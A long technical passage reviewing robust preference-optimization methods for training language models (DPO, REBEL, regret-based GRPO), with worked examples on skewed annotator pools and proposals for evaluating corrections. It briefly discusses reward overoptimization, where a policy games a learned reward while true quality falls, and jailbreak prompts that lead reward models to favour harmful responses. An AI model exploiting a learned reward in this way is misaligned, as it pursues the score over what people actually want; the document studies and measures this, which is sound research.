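Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the responses have shifted, so a small β allows large changes. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. For two responses, the rescaling cancels:

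policy odds of A over B = reference odds × exp(gap/β)

If the reward model fits a pair exactly, the reward gap is the log-odds of the fitted share. The factor is those odds raised to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power when β = 0.1. DPO leads to the same formula. The table applies it to the two-group example, with a reference model that gives A and B equal probability.

| Reward model | Fitted share | Gap | Factor at β = 0.1 | Policy's probability of A |
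|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pool | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| Matches the population | 0.60 | 0.41 | 58 | 98% |
| RU loss, Γ = 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 7 | 88% |

A bias of ten percentage points in the labels makes the factor about 83 times too large.

### What a smaller gap changes

The error barely changes the policy if the reference model has no preference between A and B, because the policy nearly always gives A whether the factor is 58 or 4,800. The error matters more when the reference model prefers B. If the reference model gives B 100 times as often as A, the policy gives A 98% of the time with the pool's gap, 37% with the population's gap and 7% with the robust gap. An inflated gap can therefore override even a strong preference in the reference model.

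For a single pair, a developer could get the same result by raising β, since a gap of 0.85 with β = 0.42 also gives a factor of 7. But a larger β weakens every preference, while the RU loss mainly weakens contested ones. For a pair on which 90% of the pool agrees, raising β to 0.42 reduces the factor from 3.5 billion to about 180. The RU loss with Γ = 1.5 reduces it only to 34 million, so the policy still follows the clear preference.

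The RU loss can shrink the reward gap on a pair that annotators judged directly, but it cannot reverse the preference, so it cannot make the policy favor B there. Any positive gap moves the policy toward A, and as β approaches zero, the policy gives the higher-scoring response every time. The next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen member of the population gets the response they prefer, again with β = 0.1 and an indifferent reference model.

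| Reward model | Pool share 0.70, population share 0.60 | Pool share 0.625, population share 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pool | 60.0% | 45.1% |
| RU loss, Γ = 1.5 | 57.6% | 50.0% |
| Matches the population | 59.7% | 53.8% |

Worst-case training loses 2.4 percentage points when the pool ranks the responses correctly and gains about five when it ranks them wrongly, a little over half of what an accurate reward model would gain. By this measure, overconfidence in the right answer does no harm, because always giving the majority's choice satisfies the most people. A developer who wants the minority's choice to appear sometimes would count that overconfidence as a harm when reading the first column.

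Errors left in the scores also affect the policy. With Γ = 2, the RU loss pushes the scores of the original pair toward equality, but a real network may leave an accidental gap. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the policy's odds of choosing the higher-scored response by 2.7, and a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by 20.

Some methods amplify preferences less. Horwitz and colleagues build on methods that treat training as a game between two policies, with the probability of winning a comparison as the payoff. In their formula for the solution, the log-odds change by the difference in win probabilities divided by β. If A and B are the only responses, that difference is the share preferring A minus 0.5. With β = 0.1, shares of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 multiply the odds of A by 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6. β is not directly comparable between the two approaches, but a win probability cannot exceed one, whereas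 a reward gap has no upper limit.

### What the experiments changed between training and testing

Ramesh and colleagues proposed an early robust method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, in 2024. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method computes a separate DPO loss for each group and trains on the worst weighting of those losses. If any weighting is allowed in the two-group example, the possible shares run from 0.40 to 0.80, so a flexible model ends up indifferent between A and B. The method requires a record of which group supplied each comparison, so it does not address unrecorded characteristics.

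Later methods dropped the groups and allowed any shift within a set distance of the data. Xu and colleagues took this approach, as did Mandal and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Sahu and Wells (*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, 2026).

| Work | Shifts that training allows | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Up to a fraction ρ of the total weight moves between comparisons | Prompts and datasets |
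| Xu and colleagues | Comparisons become more or less common (KL distance), or change slightly themselves (Wasserstein distance) | The reward functions that produced the labels |
| Sahu and Wells | The same two distances, or chi-squared distance, applied to prompts and sampled responses | Reward functions, and in one test the whole dataset |
| Kim and colleagues | The share for each pair moves within a range | Randomly reversed labels |

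### New tasks

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Google's small Gemma-2B model on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% with ρ = 0.2, a difference close in size to the standard errors. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions. Average accuracy dropped to 61.0% with ρ = 0.4 and to 46.4%, worse than guessing, with ρ = 1.

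The shape of the allowed set probably explains the collapse. The set limits the total weight that can move but not the weight on any one comparison, so all the moved weight goes to the comparison with the highest loss. With ρ = 0.2, that comparison receives an extra fifth of its batch's total weight. With ρ = 1, each update uses only one comparison, which may well be mislabeled. A bound of Γ instead caps the weight of every comparison.

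Mandal and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the robust reward models and the same kind of reweighting. With ρ = 0.1, scores on two unfamiliar datasets rose from 66.9 to 68.1 and from 59.9 to 61.6, but larger values brought no consistent gain. Their robust version of DPO raised the score on one of those datasets from 61.1 to 64.4, and on held-out data from the training dataset from 60.9 to as much as 64.5. Protection against new tasks cannot explain the gain on the held-out data, so the reweighting must have helped in some other way too.

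### Changed preferences

Xu and colleagues tested a case closer to a skewed annotator pool. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on labels from a reward function that put most of its weight on expressing fear and a little on expressing anger. They then scored the model's responses with increasing weight on anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the original mix and got worse as the weights shifted, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. The training algorithm was not given the weights, just as a developer has no data on a trait that wasn't recorded. But every label came from one blended reward function, unlike labels from a pool of annotators who disagree with each other.

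Their KL version weights each comparison by the exponential of its loss divided by a constant, so high-loss comparisons count more. Their Wasserstein version adds a penalty when small changes to a comparison would change its loss a lot. In a larger test, they trained Llama models on labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores many qualities separately. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the KL version raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and the score for mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered one for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks have checkable answers and measure whether a model kept its skills during preference training, so a model can do well on them while reflecting the tastes of a narrow group.

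Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it would take 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed for ordinary DPO, whose bound shrinks with the square root. Sahu and Wells later proved that robust versions of another algorithm, REBEL, can match the square-root rate with either the KL or the Wasserstein distance. They expect the same to hold for DPO if its loss meets certain conditions.

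In each round of REBEL, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy until the change in its log-odds between them is proportional to the reward gap. The next round starts from the new policy instead of the original reference model, so the effect of a gap adds up across rounds. A gap of 0.20 has the same effect after about four rounds as a gap of 0.85 has after one, so over many rounds shrinking the gap only delays the result.

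The robust versions of REBEL also take the reward model's scores as given. They guard against the policy fitting those scores badly on some prompts and responses. If the scores came from a skewed pool of annotators, a robust policy would reproduce the skew more evenly across prompts.

In their broadest test, Sahu and Wells trained on preferences from ArmoRM and tested on human comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 study. They counted a comparison as a win if training raised the probability of the response people chose relative to the one people rejected.

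| Method | Wins, 1-billion-parameter model | Wins, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO, robust (KL) | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, robust (chi-squared) | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Robustness accounts for about three of the five percentage points between DPO and the best method, and the switch to REBEL accounts for the rest. In this test, the source of the preferences changed from a reward model to people, but the prompts and responses changed too, so the effect of different tastes cannot be separated from the effect of different subject matter. Anthropic's annotators were also not a representative sample.

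### Reversed labels

Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, has the set of shifts most like the bound Γ. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 comparisons. A reward model supplied the true shares, and they then reversed the preferences with a fixed probability. They measured how often the same reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response.

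| Preferences reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO (an earlier robust method) | Best DPO-PRO setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The paper's text describes DPO-PRO as best at every noise level on this measure, but the paper's figures show it last at 30%. The effect of the noise on the shares may explain this. With 30% of preferences reversed, a true share of 0.70 appears as 0.58. The data already understate the preference, and a robust loss moves it even closer to a tie. With 60% reversed, the same share appears as 0.46. The less preferred response then appears to be the favorite, so weakening the apparent preference helps.

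Results from a second task don't fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model to write rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health program, with a language model as the judge. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method performed about as well as an earlier self-reflection method and required less computation to run.

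Random reversal of labels moves every preference share toward the opposite answer by a fixed rule, whereas an over-represented group of annotators can make some preferences look too strong and others too weak.

None of the four works in the table tests what happens when annotators are unrepresentative in a way the data doesn't record. Such a test would train on one group of people, hide the trait that sets them apart, and judge the policy by the preferences of a different population. Horwitz and colleagues include a term for risk across annotators in the general form of their loss, but they focus on risk across rival responses and simply average over annotators.

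### Loss or regret for a policy

Robust training can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it usually optimizes the wrong quantity. They study overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses peaks and then falls. For each prompt, they allow the learned rewards to be wrong by up to δ in total across all possible responses.

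Standard robust training maximizes the lowest average reward within this budget, which works out as

average learned reward − δ × (highest probability of any response)

The second term penalizes a policy for concentrating on one response, however good that response is. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same true rewards. This is equivalent to maximizing

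average learned reward − highest value of (learned reward − δ × probability)

Here the penalty depends on the response with the highest learned reward after a deduction for the probability the policy already gives it. The policy shifts probability first to responses whose learned reward is close to the best, and to poor responses only if δ is large.

With two responses, both rules give A every time if δ is smaller than the gap, because no allowed error could then make B better. Once δ exceeds the gap, standard robust training switches at once to an even split, while the regret rule gives A a probability of

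1/2 + gap/(2δ)

In the original two-group example, a bound of Γ = 2 allows a population share as low as 0.40, or a gap of −0.41. The learned gap is 0.85, so covering that case requires a δ of 1.25. With that δ, standard robust training produces a policy that gives A half the time. The regret rule is less cautious, as minimax regret is for a single pair, and its policy gives A 84% of the time.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues turned the rule into a reward bonus. Their algorithm modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimization, unrelated to the group-robust method above), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The modified version adds the bonus to each response's reward before that comparison. In the underlying theory, the bonus is δ multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The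 weight is larger for responses that have a high learned reward and a low probability under the current policy. The budget also grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with one reward model for training and a larger, held-out one for evaluation. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest improvement over the initial model, as measured by the held-out reward model and averaged over five runs.

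| Method | Peak held-out reward |
|---|---|
| Regret, full method | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 |
| Standard robust training | 0.79 |

Standard robust training did worse than no protection, which supports the criticism that it is too pessimistic. The simpler version of the regret objective fell short of GRPO, so the objective alone does not explain the best result. Spreading the bonus over several responses and adjusting the budget during training both helped. The learned reward keeps rising after the peak, so finding the peak requires the held-out reward.

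### What the regret result means for a skewed pool

The experiment evaluated the policy with a second, held-out reward model, not a sample of people. If both reward models had learned from annotators with the same tastes, a policy could improve on both scores while moving away from what the population prefers. Wang and colleagues also used the held-out model to choose the initial budget and tune other settings. A developer with an unrepresentative annotator pool has no such model unless they collect representative labels.

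Their theoretical argument for the regret rule is a proof that it earns at least as much true reward as standard robust training if the learned rewards rank all the responses to a prompt correctly. A skewed annotator pool can make that ranking wrong. In the version of the example where only 10% of Group 2 prefers A, the learned reward is 0.51 higher for A than for B, although most of the population prefers B. With a bound of Γ = 2, which corresponds to a δ of 1.61, the regret rule gives A 66% of the time. The even split from standard robust training would serve this population better.

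The errors the budget allows also differ from those a skewed annotator pool produces. In the worst case for the regret rule, the whole error falls on a single response. If the pool favors caution too much, the scores of all cautious responses are too high together, a pattern the budget doesn't reflect.

Knowing the direction of the bias would help here, although Wang and colleagues do not consider it. Suppose the developer knows that the true gap is no larger than the learned one but may be smaller by up to δ. If the policy gives A with probability x, its largest regret is (1 − x) × gap if A is really better, and x × (δ − gap) if B is. Setting the two equal gives

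x = gap/δ

For the pair that the pool ranks wrongly, this lowers A's probability from 66% to 32%, so the policy favors B, as the population does. The policy switches to B whenever δ is more than twice the learned gap. If the developer had the direction of the bias wrong and the population liked A even more than the pool does, the same rule would give most users the response that fewer people prefer.

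## Testing whether the correction worked

To judge a corrected reward model, a developer needs comparisons from people outside the annotator pool. The uncorrected model scores better on labels from the pool because it fits the pool best. In the two-group example, the pool share is 0.70 and the population share is 0.60.

| Training | Predicted share | Log loss, pool | Log loss, population | Accuracy, population |
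|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.696 | 60% |
| RU loss, Γ = 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 60% |
| Matches the population | 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.673 | 60% |

The robust model's loss is 0.047 higher than the ordinary model's on the pool's labels and 0.018 lower in the population. If the pool was representative after all, the correction raises the population loss by 0.047. Sahoo and colleagues plot the loss on the pool against the loss in the population for every Γ, and a developer should report both. If 0.70 and 0.60 were the only possible population shares, this correction would be worth making only if the chance of 0.60 were at least 73%.

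Accuracy is the same in every row because all three models rank A first. Raj proves that stretching or shifting a person's scores cannot change which response scores higher, so it cannot change accuracy. The RU loss mostly narrows the gaps between scores, so a successful correction may leave accuracy unchanged. PAIR similarly improved calibration but barely changed F1. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, reject accuracy for a similar reason. They aim to match the share of people who prefer each response, not to predict the majority's choice.

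Accuracy is still worth reporting on pairs where the annotator pool and the population prefer different responses, because reweighting or an offset can correct the reward model's ranking of those pairs.

### What to measure

The main measure should be log loss on a representative sample, compared with the 0.693 that a model gets by scoring all responses equally. Calibration error then shows how far the predicted shares are from the real ones, which Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues measure as the average squared difference. They define it for a set of reward models that vote, but it also works for one model's predicted share.

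With only n people per pair, chance differences inflate the result:

measured error = true error + average of q(1 − q)/n

For a population share of 0.60 and five people per pair, the extra term is 0.048, while a bias of ten percentage points adds only 0.01. A developer can therefore learn little from a single model's raw figure. But the term is the same for every model, so it cancels when the developer compares two models on the same pairs.

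If most pairs have only one or two labels, the developer can group pairs with similar score gaps and check how often the higher-scoring response wins. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for an OpenAI project that scored responses against criteria written by the public, and larger gaps did predict more wins. The higher-scoring response won slightly over 60% of the time both among 685 people who had helped to write the criteria and among 297 who had not. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a set of pairs, so a developer should repeat the check for each topic.

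Averages can also hide losses for particular groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained for seven countries in PRISM. One version of the method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.7%, but accuracy rose 6.7 points for Mexico and fell 1.4 points for South Africa. The test sets held only 15% of each country's participants, so some of these changes may be noise.

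Evaluations by group should compare different models on the same people. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers did better on judgments from people aged 38 or over, whichever group had supplied the training data. A lower loss for older people may therefore mean only that their answers are easier to predict.

### Splitting by person

A random split of the comparisons puts the same people in the training and test data. *Beyond Demographics* distinguishes this from an annotator split, in which nobody in the test set appears in training. The difference matters because a model can learn to recognize individuals. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that a language model could often identify which annotator wrote an example from its text. People who write their own prompts may be just as recognizable.

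Raj's study of PEBS, the method that adjusts for how each person uses the rating scale, is a good example of how to split the data. It divided 1,391 PRISM participants into 1,113 for training and 278 for testing, and kept all of each person's comparisons in the same group. The reward model predicted 64.0% of the test participants' choices. They had joined the study in the same way as the training participants, so this result shows that the model generalizes to new people, but not whether it generalizes to a different population.

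Raj tested the per-person adjustments differently, on further ratings from the same people whose earlier ratings had set the adjustments. Error fell by 8.6%, mostly from adjusting for generous or harsh raters, which does not affect comparisons. On pairs, the average log loss fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. Accuracy stayed at 68.3%, and predictions got worse for 28% of people.

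The adjustments need about five ratings from a person to beat a single adjustment shared by everyone, so they cannot directly correct for people who never joined the pool. They may help indirectly. Raj used them to relabel the training pairs, then trained new language models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on people absent from training rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another, although those people were still PRISM participants.

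### A feasible experiment

A researcher can deliberately skew a pool of annotators, hide the trait that skews it, and see which method comes closest to the preferences of a balanced group. Community Alignment suits this test better than PRISM, where each prompt has only one annotator. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2,582 Community Alignment prompts have answers from at least ten people, so the pool share and the population share can be calculated from the same responses. The dataset's designers also had a model write responses that differ from one another, which gives people more to disagree about.

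Its participants picked one response out of four, so the share that prefers A to B has to be calculated from those who picked A or B. CoVal's participants ranked all four responses, but there were only about 1,000 of them.

The experiment would have four steps:

1. Divide the people at random into candidates for the training pool, a small calibration group, and a test group with equal numbers from Group 1 and Group 2. Reserve some of the shared prompts for testing.
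2. Draw a training pool with 75% of its labels from Group 1, and delete the trait from the data. Draw a second pool of the same size with equal numbers of labels from each group.
3. Train every method on both pools, and repeat with several random draws.
4. Score each model on the test group's answers to the reserved prompts, first with equal weights and then with weights of 1.5 for Group 1 and 0.5 for Group 2.

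The second set of weights recreates the skewed pool, so the same people show both the benefit and the downside of a correction. Sahoo and colleagues measured the downside this way in their hospital experiment.

Reward models are often too confident on new data, so any method that narrows the gaps between scores may reduce the loss even if the pool has no bias. The balanced pool is a check for this. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that reward models grew very confident on easy training pairs but did not recognize similar pairs they had not seen. The experiment should therefore include an ordinary model whose scores are all divided by one constant, chosen on held-out labels from the pool. If the RU loss does no better than this model, dividing the scores would have been simpler.

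The hidden trait has to affect preferences, so the researcher should first check this by training a model on each group. Lerner and colleagues found that a model trained on one group's judgments usually did not outperform models trained on other groups when tested on the first group. Education would be a poor choice of trait in Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues found that nearly all participants with at most a secondary education came from a second wave of recruitment, so a difference between education groups could reflect how people joined. Age may be safer. If no recorded trait affects preferences enough, the researcher could sort people by how often they choose the more cautious response on a separate set of prompts. This guarantees a difference in preferences, but it favors the RU loss because selection then depends directly on people's answers.

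The test group does not have to be huge. For pairs like the one in the example, about 700 independent labels would give an 80% chance of detecting that a prediction of 0.60 beats one of 0.70. If the bias were only five points, it would take about 3,000. Labels from one person are not independent, so the researcher should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole people. If this dependence quadrupled the number of labels needed, the smaller bias would take about 12,000, or 180 people at Community Alignment's median of 67 each. The training is also practical, since Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 small reward models on each of two datasets.

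### Predictions to write down first

The researcher should choose one Γ in advance, using a method available to a real developer, and report results for the other values separately. Picking the Γ that does best on the test group would overstate how well the RU loss works. The values suggested earlier (1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2) roughly cover the range of bias possible given the group shares, and a Γ of 3 serves as a check.

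The directional methods require the researcher to order the responses in each pair by an attribute such as caution and to estimate the direction from the calibration group. These methods should use minimax regret, because under minimax loss an upward direction only restores ordinary training. "Loss" in the table means log loss in the balanced test group after training on the skewed pool.

| Method | Result in its favor | Result against it |
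|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, scores divided by a constant | Loss close to that of a model trained on the balanced pool | Loss clearly higher than that |
| Reweighting on the remaining traits | Much of that difference disappears | No gain, or a higher loss because of unequal weights |
| RU loss with reweighting | Lower loss than reweighting alone, but no such gain when the pool is balanced | Similar gains with both pools, or the lowest loss at Γ = 3 |
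| Regret without a direction | Lower loss than ordinary training, with no topic much worse | No difference from ordinary training |
| Regret with the right direction | Lower loss than without a direction | No gain from the direction |
| Regret with the wrong direction | Higher loss than ordinary training, as in the Italian election test | A lower loss, which would mean that the direction was not what helped |
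| Known offset | Lower loss than adding the calibration group's labels to the training data | No advantage over adding those labels |

The last comparison is necessary because the offset uses representative labels that the other methods lack. Each criterion should have its own rows because the choice of criterion can greatly affect the results. In Lei and colleagues' experiment on assigning people to a treatment, different robust objectives produced very different rules. Their results also stopped changing once Γ reached 1.5, because the outcomes had only two values. Preferences behave similarly, since a pair with a pool share of 0.60 stays at a tie for every Γ above 1.25. A flat curve at high values of Γ is therefore not evidence that the method is stable.

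### Published tests

There seems to be no published test of the RU loss, with or without a direction, on preferences from people outside the annotator pool. Mandal and colleagues, for example, used standard benchmarks.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used the closest design in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They simulated annotators who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often each kind judged prompts that suited its objective. When annotators saw only matching prompts, accuracy on the mismatched combinations was just below 55%, and improved as the training data included more of them. But the reward models received each annotator's objective as an input, so the trait was not hidden. They did not try a robust loss and reported only accuracy.

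### Signs of failure

A correction can lower the log loss by making the reward model useless, since even a model with no preferences has a lower loss than the ordinary one in the two-group example. The developer should therefore track the typical size of the reward gap and the proportion of pairs with a predicted share near 0.5. In MultiPref, a dataset Halpern and colleagues used to study calibration, the majority on a pair averaged 63% of annotators, and a Γ of 1.35 erases a preference of that size.

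Gains that appear only on noisy pairs are another warning, because narrowing the gaps on such pairs can help whether or not the pool is skewed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, the same rate that random errors in 20% of answers would produce. They were less consistent when they had called a response only "slightly better." Asking some test participants to judge pairs twice would identify the noisy ones. If the RU loss is correcting selection, it should help most on pairs where Group 1 and Group 2 consistently disagree.

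The best Γ may also differ between topics. Some variation is normal, because the same skew matters more where the groups disagree more. Lerner and colleagues found that people's judgments of whether a moderator should treat two comments alike depended on whether the comments mentioned gender, race or religion. But if the lowest loss is at Γ = 1 for medical questions and at Γ = 2 for political ones, a single value will harm one topic or leave the other uncorrected. Before setting separate values, the developer should confirm the difference on people whose data wasn't used to find it, because on a small topic, one of six settings could easily come out best by chance.

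## Where a known, bounded shift fails for human feedback

The bound Γ describes one kind of error, which comes from asking the right question of the wrong mix of people. It rests on two assumptions: that for every pair of responses, a definite share of the population prefers one to the other, and that the share among annotators differs only because some people were more likely to become annotators. Health surveys and election polls fit these assumptions fairly well. Human feedback departs from them in several ways, some of which would remain even with a perfect random sample of annotators.

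### Nothing to calibrate against

Arletti could estimate the size and direction of each coalition's bias because Italy had published the 2018 election results. In their mental health experiment, Sahoo and colleagues could use the telephone survey, which had a 44% response rate, as a substitute for the truth. Developers have neither an official count of which medical answer people prefer nor an established survey of those preferences.

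A developer has to deploy one reward model, and so has to pick one value for the bound. This weakens the best defense of using a bound, which is that it was never meant to be an estimate and an analyst can report results for a range of values.

Even the true size of a shift may be a poor guide to the best setting. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with CVaR and related methods to protect whichever group the model served worst. In one task, recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. In theory, the right choice was therefore to train on the worst 0.8% of losses, but both versions of their own method did best with this setting at 25%.

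They found this out because their validation data listed each example's group. When they ignored the group labels and chose the model with the lowest CVaR on the validation data, the results were unsatisfactory, and they left the problem open. A developer who worries about an unrecorded characteristic has the same problem, because there are no group labels to use.

### Answers that change

A population share is a fixed number only if people would give roughly the same answer if asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often would not, because some people answer without having a view and others form one on the spot from whatever the wording or the moment brings to mind.

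In PRISM, some participants rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. Their ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such cases. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

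These figures probably overstate the problem for comparisons, because the effect of a generous or harsh mood cancels out. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Still, in the small repeated-comparison study described earlier, people chose the same side only 68% of the time.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half, so their errors would not average out as independent errors would. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

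The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but the results section reports them as the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only 6.6 points. The 18.6% applies to small groups of annotators, where removing people at random would also overturn some narrow majorities. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

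The bound's target becomes unclear when some annotators have no preference and label at random. Suppose that 20% of the labels on a pair are coin flips from such people, and that 75% of the other labels favor A. The pool share is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the population matches the pool, the target could be 0.70, the share who would pick A if asked, or 0.75, the share among people who have a preference. Selection doesn't cause this difference, so no value of Γ can determine which target is right. With Γ = 1.5, the RU loss would predict 0.55, which is further from both targets than the pool share is.

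A developer could define the population share as the share of people who would choose a given answer to this exact question under these exact conditions. Γ would then be meaningful again, but only for that wording and setting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They object that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference, or from someone who reacts to the order of the responses.

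Another option is to ask some questions twice and give less weight to people whose answers change. Recruiters could not screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weighting improves reward models. It would also reduce the influence of people with unsettled opinions, which is a problem if annotators are meant to represent the public.

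### Annotators under strain

Annotators' answers may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who work under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, especially to users in distress. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such a response by δ, then

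observed share = unaffected share + fδ

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a share of 0.50 becomes 0.53. The reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12, which multiplies the policy's odds of giving the supportive response by 3.3 when β = 0.1. A bound of Γ = 1.07 would be enough to cover this shift.

The usual ways of choosing Γ would miss the job's effect on annotators' answers. The group-share method assumes that annotators answer like other members of their group. If the pool's group shares matched the population's, the method would give a Γ of 1 even if the job had changed the annotators' answers. Comparing two suppliers would also miss the effect if both imposed similar working conditions.

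Shared conditions also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation widens the uncertainty around the share but does not change its average.

These figures are all illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but it does not measure the effect in people who compare responses. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. It is still unknown whether the same conditions are common in preference work, and whether they change the labels.

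A developer could test the hypothesis. If it is right, preferences should drift during long sessions or after many distressing prompts, even after the developer accounts for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Stable preferences would make the hypothesis less likely. An external researcher can look for emotional language in a finished model's responses, but a company might have trained for that style deliberately.

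### One score for conflicting preferences

Even if the pool is a perfect sample and everyone's preferences are stable, a reward model must still combine the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or the standard the annotator was told to apply.

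They prove that if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, the learned scores rank the responses by Borda count, which here means each response's average chance of being preferred to another response.

This ranking can differ from the average reward, as in the following example. Everyone always picks the response that gives them the higher reward.

| Response | Reward for 60% of people | Reward for the other 40% | Average reward | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
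|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −1.24 |

A has the highest average reward, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks B first, because B beats C every time while A beats C only 60% of the time. If the dataset had no comparisons with C, the reward model would put A ahead of B by 0.41. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on a third response that almost nobody wants.

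The pool is representative here, so the correct Γ is 1. Raising Γ doesn't help much, since at Γ = 1.25 the RU loss still ranks B above A by 0.20. Reweighting cannot help either, because the groups are already the right sizes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The information slightly inconveniences the majority and matters a great deal to the minority, but comparisons count each person's preference equally. In general, comparisons cannot recover the average reward, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average reward if variation from hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. This assumption about the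 variation is reasonable for random error, but not for a topic that matters much more to one group than to another.

One defense of reward models is that Borda count is a reasonable way to combine preferences because it limits the influence of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues agree that catering to such people could be dangerous. But Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% in the example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first. Γ limits how much the mix of people may distort the labels, but it does not correct for misreporting.

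Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. A version of the new model that scores each response by the low end of its range cut this to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

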